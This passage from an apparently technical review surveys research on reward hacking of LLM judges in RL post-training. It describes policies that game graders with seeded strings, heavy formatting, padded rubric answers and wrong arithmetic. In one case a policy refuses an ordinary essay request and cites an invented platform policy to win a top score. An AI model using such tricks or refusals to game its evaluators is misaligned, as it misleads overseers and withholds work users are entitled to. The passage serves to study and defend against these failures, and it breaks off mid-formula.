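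Newer judges differ just as widely. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026 with the same prompt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and every other string less often. A judge that rejects almost every empty answer may therefore still have one severe flaw, which a developer would find only by testing for it.

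### Hard prompts

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before training. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took hold, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, seven showed exploitation on the hard set alone and none on the easy set alone. The two sets also differ somewhat in source.

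GRPO's normalisation offers an explanation. Suppose that the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, giving them 1 and the others 0. The group's mean reward is then $q$, so an accepted answer lies $1-q$ above it. Lyu and colleagues compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which makes it $\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}q(1-q)}$. The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

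$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. (The earlier examples had 2.65 because their standard deviation was computed by dividing by eight instead of seven.) If it accepts seven, each accepted answer's advantage is 0.35. In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the exploits on each set, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

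The difference grows once rejections are included. The judge sometimes rejects a pattern, and each rejection has a negative advantage. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the pattern's advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. For a pattern that the judge accepts 69% of the time, the expression equals 1.18 at $q=0.21$, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.10 at $q=0.64$, which is typical of the easy ones. A pattern accepted half the time would become more common on the hard problems and less common on the easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expression by the propensity, the resulting score predicted exploitation even better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993, mostly because it gave low scores to patterns that stayed rare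 on easy problems.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would not remove the difference between hard and easy problems. The researchers calculate that an accepted exploit would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones, because subtracting the mean is enough to give rare successes a larger advantage. Removing all the hard prompts would also remove the rare correct answers from which the policy may learn most.

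*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers a loose parallel. It tested five commercial and open models, without training them, in text games they could win by cheating. Most of the models cheated more often as the games became harder.

### A later exploit can replace the first

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In the table above, the policy trained against Qwen2.5-7B began writing "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{".

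The expression for the average advantage explains this too. At the start, the judge accepts about 21% of answers, and it accepts both patterns more often than that. The policy writes "{" almost four times as often as "Thought process:", so "{" is rewarded more often and spreads. Once "{" fills most of each group, the judge accepts about 69% of the group's answers, and the average advantage of "{" falls to near zero. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, is still above average and becomes more common, while honest attempts at hard problems are now far below average.

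In six of the study's runs, a second exploit replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. But a pattern can replace another only if the policy is still writing it. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted the appeal to unnamed theorems 90% of the time, but the policy had stopped writing it by the time the other pattern dominated, so it never took over. The exploit a developer sees in a run's outputs may therefore not be the judge's worst flaw, and blocking it with a rule may only lead the policy to another.

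### How far the result extends

The experiment covered only one small policy, 14 known patterns and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Larger policies may find exploits that nobody has listed, and a developer cannot calculate the exposure of an unknown pattern. Testing the prediction also required seeded patterns. In three control runs without them, against the most exploitable judge and on hard problems, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

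These controls don't show that an unseeded policy is safe. Even if a judge had accepted all the patterns that the original policy wrote, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. If the timing rule held that far beyond the data, exploitation would begin only after more than 9,000 steps. But exposure grows with the number of answers per step. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues, and their unseeded policy began to exploit the judge after only about 450 steps. That policy was also larger and had different habits, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

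Seeding can also happen by accident. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles, each with a small test program that the solver could edit. They kept the solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do when collecting training data. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for example by changing the test so that it always succeeded.

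Of the eight models they trained directly with GRPO, two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other models on the o4-mini solutions before GRPO training. During that training, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose from near zero to between 80% and 90%, but Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat. In a further test, three smaller models began cheating earlier when the share of cheating examples was larger. The grader was a test program, not an LLM judge, but the experiment shows that ordinary data collection can produce a propensity as large as the one Lyu and colleagues seeded.

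### An exploit that looks like a good answer

Better formatting is harder to spot in a sample of outputs than a "{", and a policy can learn to use it without any seeding. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident among 16 GRPO runs with four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each response with the correct answer and gave a 1 if it judged the response correct.

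For about 400 steps nothing unusual happened. Then the share of responses that GPT-4o judged correct rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the policy had never trained on. The policy raised its scores without learning the facts, by writing long responses with headings, bold text, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. GPT-4o often accepted these responses even when the answer was wrong.

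Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the responses judged correct, but the detailed results show that it is a share of all responses. The share among those judged correct was about 15%. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy was so much lower in this sample than the 95% on the training curve. Matching words is a rough test, since a correct answer can use different words. But the untrained model scored slightly higher on this test, at 8.0%, even though GPT-4o judged only 5.3% of its responses correct.

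Random variation in the judge can't explain the gap. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, the judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed between 32% and 34%. Su then asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to several models' responses without changing the answers. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and other models gained similar amounts. This suggests that the judge favoured formatting in general, and that the policy had learned to exploit an existing bias. The test assumes that GPT-4o changed only the format. If it also corrected some facts, part of the gain was real.

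Exposure could explain this case, though nobody measured it. Headings appeared in up to 22% of the other runs' HotpotQA responses, so these policies already used formatting often, unlike "{". But Qwen3-4B did not exploit the judge in the three runs with other reward mixtures, and none of the other three models did so in any run. Either the conditions were unusual or chance played a large part, and single runs aren't enough to tell which.

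Su later replaced the judge's long, detailed prompt with a five-line one that tells the judge to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su saw no further exploitation in many more runs, but 15 of the 16 runs with the old prompt had also looked normal.

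## Whether a stronger judge or a detailed rubric removes the problem

A stronger judge could remove some exploits, because a pattern that the judge never accepts has an exposure of zero under the exposure formula. For example, a competent reader would never accept "{" as the answer to a mathematics problem. This doesn't establish that weak judges are the only cause of such exploits, or that better judges will end them all.

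The argument relies on two assumptions. One is that a judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers also accepts fewer of the unusual answers that a policy finds during training. The other is that the judge's instructions cover everything the developers care about. If the instructions leave something out, a judge can follow them perfectly and still reward a bad answer.

### Accuracy and the depth of hacking

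*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested the first assumption on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, none specially trained for grading. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and had to answer immediately "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

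Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training by its AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. He then measured how much more lenient the judge had effectively become:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

$\text{FPR}_0$ is the judge's false-positive rate on the starting policy's answers, and FPR is the rate later in training. A value of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 1 means it accepts all of them. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, with the last two columns averaged over steps 101 to 150.

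| Judge | AUROC at the start | False-positive rate at the start | False-positive rate later | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |

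More accurate judges tended to be fooled less. Over all 12 pairs of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUROC and $h$ was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. But size predicts $h$ poorly across families, since $h$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

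These exploits were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic error, not empty strings. In one accepted answer, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Neither a filter for suspicious strings nor a quick look at a few outputs would catch this.

The stronger judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reduced the loss of accuracy but produced little improvement. The 0.5B policy solved 33% of held-out problems before training. Its accuracy fell to 9% with the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge and to 2% with OLMo-2 1B, but was still 33% after 150 steps with Qwen2.5-7B. No policy-judge pair's average rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting value. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, with the same training settings, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error,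 so the judges may not be why it failed to improve.

Wang's comparison of two policy-judge pairs suggests that the outcome depends on the judge's own accuracy, whereas some researchers expect it to depend on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. The 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge had a wider gap, in both parameters and measured skill, than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge. If the gap determined when hacking began, it should have begun no earlier in the first pair. But $h$ reached 0.5 after about 26 steps in that pair, compared with about 90 in the second. Still, 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

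The correlation also applies only to judges without special training. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning made a judge both more accurate and easier to exploit. All of Wang's runs used small policies and a single set of easy problems, with two to four runs per pair.

Frontier judges have limits too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used them to find solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut instead of the analysis the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, a Gemini model flagged 26.4%, a Claude model 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, partly because GPT-5.2 interpreted tightened rules as allowing more flags. The judges' remaining errors were mostly missed shortcuts, which occurred on problems beyond the judge's ability. A judge strong enough for today's tasks may therefore be too weak for harder ones.

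### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges had to answer immediately. A judge that first works through the solution might detect that 5, 8 and 28 don't add up to 31. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge on general requests with no exact checker, such as writing an essay.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their reference grader. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges on these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO to match its scores. Each judge served as the sole reward in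 GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps, which trained three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked it. The judge's scores climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Adding a KL penalty at any of four strengths did not change this.

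With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The policies ended up scoring high with both the training judge and the reference judge, so a developer who checked only the gap between the two scores would have considered these runs successful.

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, a note that the response had correctly refused, and a quote from an invented policy that banned exactly this request. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Llama model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

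The judge's prompt already marked where the answer began and ended, and instructed the judge to treat any content crafted to obtain a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues then added rules aimed at this trick, including in the system prompt, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly programming and mathematics.

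Another Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2%, close to o3 on both sets. Its answers restated the user's request with extra requirements that the answers already met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these requirements for the user's and prefer the answer that met them. The two Qwen policies trained with reasoning judges scored much lower on this benchmark. GPT-4.1 also dates from 2025, so newer judges may be less susceptible to these tricks.

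### Why agreement with the reference predicts so little

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set hardly predicted what happened in training. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
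| 4B, reasoning, trained only with GRPO | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

The two 4B judges differed by less than one point, yet only the one that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced policies that scored well with gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues conclude that this reasoning gives the judge valuable, finer-grained supervision. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that wrote 43 tokens on average led to worse hacking than one that wrote 200, and neither matched the one that wrote 982. A 1.7B reasoning judge was also too weak, since the reference scores of the policies trained with it eventually declined.

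A less favourable explanation for the high scores is that the judge, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, may also acquire its blind spots. A trick that works on the judge then works on gpt-oss-120b too, which raises the reference score. The two explanations could both be true, and the blind spots are not unique to gpt-oss-120b, since the trick also worked on GPT-4.1.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the opposite ranking of reasoning judges and judges that answer immediately. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce a 32-billion-parameter reference grader's choices between stories. They then used the judges in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which samples two answers from the current policy and makes the one the judge prefers more likely. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed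 tests at every size, but the judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the reference grader.

When the judge and policy each had 4B parameters, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961 (a score computed from head-to-head comparisons). The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Some earlier, less accurate checkpoints of the reasoning judges also trained better policies than the final checkpoints did.

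Raychev and colleagues' reference grader answered immediately, while Liu and colleagues' reasoned first. In each study, the judges that worked the same way as the reference grader did better. This would happen if they missed the same errors as the grader, but neither study tests that explanation directly. Raychev and colleagues also trained their two kinds of judge by different methods, and a limited check with another reference grader was inconclusive.

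The studies therefore don't settle whether reasoning makes a judge safer, but they consistently show that larger judges help. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, increasing the size of the immediate judge improved the 4B policy even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

### When the judge credits criteria that an answer does not meet

A developer can keep the same judge and make its task easier with a rubric, which replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with a list of specific criteria, such as whether a medical answer names at least three symptoms. Each criterion has a weight. The judge marks each one as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria marked as met divided by the total weight. Liu and colleagues found that rubrics did not remove the problem for a non-reasoning judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud,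 Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of rubric failure. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, which the paper calls verifier failure. Or the rubric may omit something that matters, so that even correct marking rewards a worse answer.

The study trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference grades. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% of each.

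Mahmoud and colleagues measured verifier failure during training by comparing the policy's answers every 25 steps. They calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected, where "newly credited" means that the judge had not credited the criterion 25 steps earlier. This exploitation rate describes what the policy is currently learning, so it excludes wrong credits that the policy was already receiving. It is also conservative, because a credit does not count as wrong if even one panel member agrees with the judge.

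With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the new credits were wrong. With gpt-oss-120b, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate on medical questions rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

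Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations, were consistent with the panel's. The starting policy scored 0.214. Training with GPT-4o-mini raised this to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and barely declined afterwards.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a language model sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both.

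The judge is gpt-oss-120b, the same model that the models Liu and colleagues trained fooled with invented policies. Specific criteria may have made it harder to fool, since a refusal would meet few of them. Training was also shorter, at around 475 steps, whereas the reference scores in Liu and colleagues' runs rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a flat exploitation rate over 475 steps doesn't guarantee that the rate would stay flat with more training.

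### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no judge at all. A policy that has learned to satisfy rubrics should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then computed how probable the policy found these answers with and without the rubric:

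$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{cond}}_{ij}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers to each, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, computed with the question alone ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$) or with the rubric added ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$). The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

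Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target, because even before training the panel gave them 0.75 on the medical questions, compared with 0.25 for answers written without it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward was still rising at the end, long after both had peaked. A developer could therefore stop training when $\Delta$ stops rising.

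But the signal measures progress towards the rubric, so it has the same flaws as the rubric. In the runs with gpt-oss-120b, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, even though the answers had become worse in ways that the rubrics hardly covered.

### When the rubric omits what matters

To find these losses, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The paper's detailed counts don't quite match these shares. They give 86.3% and 82.2% for the 432 prompts without ties, but the preference still reverses.

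The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain why only completeness improved. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did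 not retrain with different weights to test the cause.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for the comparison without rubrics. Under these instructions, the judges had to count false claims and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These criteria put the trained policy's style at a disadvantage, although many doctors and patients would probably agree with them. No human experts compared the answers, and each configuration had only one training run. The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 and the panel preferred the untrained policy on about 57% of the 718 prompts without ties.

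A stronger judge reduced this loss too. On medical questions, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. On scientific questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Part of the damage under the weaker judge therefore came from crediting criteria that answers had not met, an error that a stronger judge can reduce. But a judge that never made this error would still give the score the rubric prescribes, even to an answer padded with irrelevant or false material that no criterion mentions.

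More rubric criteria would help only with failures that a developer can foresee. A developer can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but would find it much harder to list every way an answer could mislead. A stronger judge also can't make up for facts missing from its input, such as whether anyone has issued the refund in the invented example.

A classifier reward could make up for an omission in the rubric if it gave padded answers a low score, but it could also make padding worse. The general reward model that Li and colleagues tested favoured longer answers, so adding it to a rubric that rewards coverage would further encourage the policy to write too much.

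## Adding, multiplying, gating and penalising: what each rule demands of an exploit

The formula that combines the classifier's and judge's scores into one reward determines whether either can make up for the other's flaws. Let $c$ be the classifier's score and $j$ the judge's, both between 0 and 1. The table shows six formulas applied to two invented answers. The exploit scores 1.0 on the classifier and 0.1 on the judge, and the honest answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. The weight $w$ and threshold $t$ are both 0.5, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 1. The last column gives the judge score at which an exploit with a perfect classifier score would overtake the honest answer.

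| Rule | Reward | Exploit | Honest answer | Judge score the exploit needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $wc + (1-w)j$ | 0.55 | 0.70 | above 0.40 |
| Product | $c \cdot j$ | 0.10 | 0.48 | above 0.48 |
| Minimum | $\min(c, j)$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| Gate | $c$ if $j \ge t$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | at least 0.50 |
| Penalty | $c$ if $j \ge t$, otherwise $c - \lambda$ | 0 | 0.60 | at least 0.50 |
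| Exclusion | $c$ if $j \ge t$, otherwise left out of the update | – | 0.60 | at least 0.50 |

All six rules favour the honest answer at these settings, but the weighted sum does so only because of the weight. The exploit leads by 0.4 on the classifier and trails by 0.7 on the judge, so it wins once $0.4w$ exceeds $0.7(1-w)$, where $w$ is the classifier weight. This happens at about 0.64. Above two thirds, the exploit would win even with a judge score of zero. Under a weighted sum, an exploit therefore has to fool only one grader if that grader has enough weight. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) was an early use of addition. It had a language model answer narrow questions about a reply, such as whether the reply lectured the user, and added a weighted sum of the answers to a reward model's score.

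Under the product or the minimum, a perfect score on one grader can't make up for a score near zero on the other. The minimum is stricter, because an exploit has to beat the honest answer's lower score on both graders. Under the product, a high classifier score still helps, so an exploit that scores 1.0 from the classifier and 0.55 from the judge beats the honest answer, but it loses under the minimum. Both rules need scores on a common scale. If the classifier is a reward model whose scores can be negative, two bad scores can multiply to a good reward.

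With a gate, an exploit only has to reach the judge's threshold. Above that threshold, the policy gains only by raising the classifier's score, so the classifier remains under full optimisation pressure. Developers can also reverse the roles, so that the classifier sets the threshold and the judge ranks what passes. Meta's constrained mixture of judges (2024) used the first arrangement, counting a reward model's score only for outputs that a set of rule-based and LLM judges had found acceptable.

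A large enough penalty works like a gate. With a penalty of 0.3 instead of 1, the exploit in the table would keep a reward of 0.7 and win. The product, the minimum and the gate are the same rule if the judge returns only 0 or 1, so the choice among them matters only if the judge gives intermediate scores.

### When the judge rejects the whole group

Under three of the rules, the judge has no effect when it gives all eight answers in a group the same low score, say 0.1. In the weighted sum, its contribution cancels when the group mean is subtracted, as in the refund example. A penalty that applies to all eight answers cancels in the same way. In the product, every reward shrinks to a tenth of the classifier's score, but dividing by the standard deviation restores the differences to full size. The classifier alone then determines which answers the update reinforces, so an exploit doesn't need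 to fool the judge.

The minimum gives all eight answers 0.1 (if their classifier scores are at least that high), the gate gives them all 0, and exclusion leaves no answers to compare. All three rules therefore protect the policy here, but they also stop it from learning anything from the prompt.

### An exploit that satisfies both graders

Suppose an exploit scores 1.0 on the classifier and 0.9 on the judge, like the reply that promised the customer a refund nobody had issued. Its reward is 0.95 under the weighted sum, 0.90 under the product and the minimum, and 1.0 under the other three rules. The honest answer earns at most 0.70 under any of these rules. A judge threshold above 0.9 would block the exploit, but also the honest answer, which the judge scored at 0.8.

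Every rule in the table relies on disagreement between the graders. There is none when both overrate the same answer, and how often that happens depends on the errors they share.

### Sums can fail even when both rewards are accurate

A weighted sum can also favour the wrong behaviour even when both graders are accurate. Suppose both graders return 0 or 1 and each have a weight of 0.5. A reply full of thanks always satisfies the politeness classifier, while an attempt to solve the customer's problem satisfies the judge 30% of the time. If no reply does both, thanking earns 0.5 every time and helping earns 0.15 on average, so the policy learns to thank customers instead of trying to solve their problems.

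Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for a simplified model with two rewards. One kind of answer always earns the easy reward, and the other pursues the hard one. Let $\eta$ be the chance that an answer of either kind earns both rewards, and $\rho$ the chance that an answer pursuing the hard reward earns it in the remaining cases. If $f$ is the combination rule and treats the two rewards alike, the easy kind's average lead is

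$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big].$$

This is positive whenever the rule rewards satisfying one grader alone and neither probability is 1. Under GRPO's average update, the policy then converges on the easy kind from any starting point. The model keeps $\eta$ and $\rho$ fixed, but a real policy may get better at the hard task before it converges on the easy kind.

Li and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. The main reward was an exact check of the answer. The second reward went either to responses under 200 tokens, which can still be correct, or to negative final answers, which were right for only about 5% of problems. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts.

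| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Sum, equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Sum, 0.9 for correctness | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Gate on correctness | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

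With equal weights and a reward for brevity, both policies ended up writing only a guess of about nine tokens. Giving correctness nine times the weight prevented this collapse in only one of four cases. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight automatically to enforce a constraint, failed in all four.

The minimum's failure is more surprising, because it gives no reward for brevity alone. But it also gives no reward for a correct solution that is too long. The starting models' responses averaged nearly 500 tokens, and fewer than 1% were both short and correct. A blind guess is short and sometimes right, so guessing earned more reward than careful work. Training with the minimum did increase the share of short, correct responses, which is what it rewards, from 0.6% to 12.5% for the smaller model. A strict rule can therefore stop an exploit from being rewarded and still steer the policy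 towards useless behaviour.

The successful gate gives partial credit. With correctness $R_P$ and the second reward $R_A$, both 0 or 1, it pays

$$R = R_P \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. At $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. The policy can first learn to solve problems and then to shorten its solutions. The 4B policy's responses became 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone. The gate also preserved accuracy in programming tasks where the second reward was for speed. On these tasks, a sum with equal weights reduced the smaller model's success rate from 17.6% before training to 9.6%, as it wrote fast programs that were wrong.

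A developer who combines a classifier with a judge has to decide which one should be the gate. Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that moves the policy less, measured by KL divergence per token. In their tests, the second reward moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the method always chose correctness. But the method assumes that at least one reward has no rare shortcut for the policy to discover, and an exact check is far more likely to meet that condition than a classifier or an LLM judge. The experiments don't show what happens when the gate itself can be exploited.

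### The cost of a false rejection

A rule that requires high scores from both graders also fails a good answer when either grader wrongly scores it low. If the judge mistakenly gives the honest answer 0.1 instead of 0.8, the answer's reward falls from 0.70 to 0.35 under the weighted sum, from 0.48 to 0.06 under the product, and from 0.60 to 0 under the gate.

Suppose a classifier accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, while a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires both approvals accepts only 2% of bad answers but rejects 28% of good ones. The average reward gap between good and bad answers is then 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. Each grader alone also produces a gap of 0.70, so requiring both doesn't strengthen the average learning signal here. Having fewer false acceptances may still be worth the extra false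 rejections, because a policy can learn to exploit only the false acceptances.

The loss is greatest on hard prompts, where a strict rule may reject the only good answer in the group. Even exact rules can reject many good answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several checkers on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones, and another accepted just 10.1% of the right ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

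### Ranking answers within a verifier's classes

Tao and colleagues combine the two in a method called HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which gives rejected answers different rewards instead of a uniform zero. It first divides a group into the answers that the checker accepts and those that it rejects. Within each class, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes nearly 1. With $s$ as the rescaled score, the reward is

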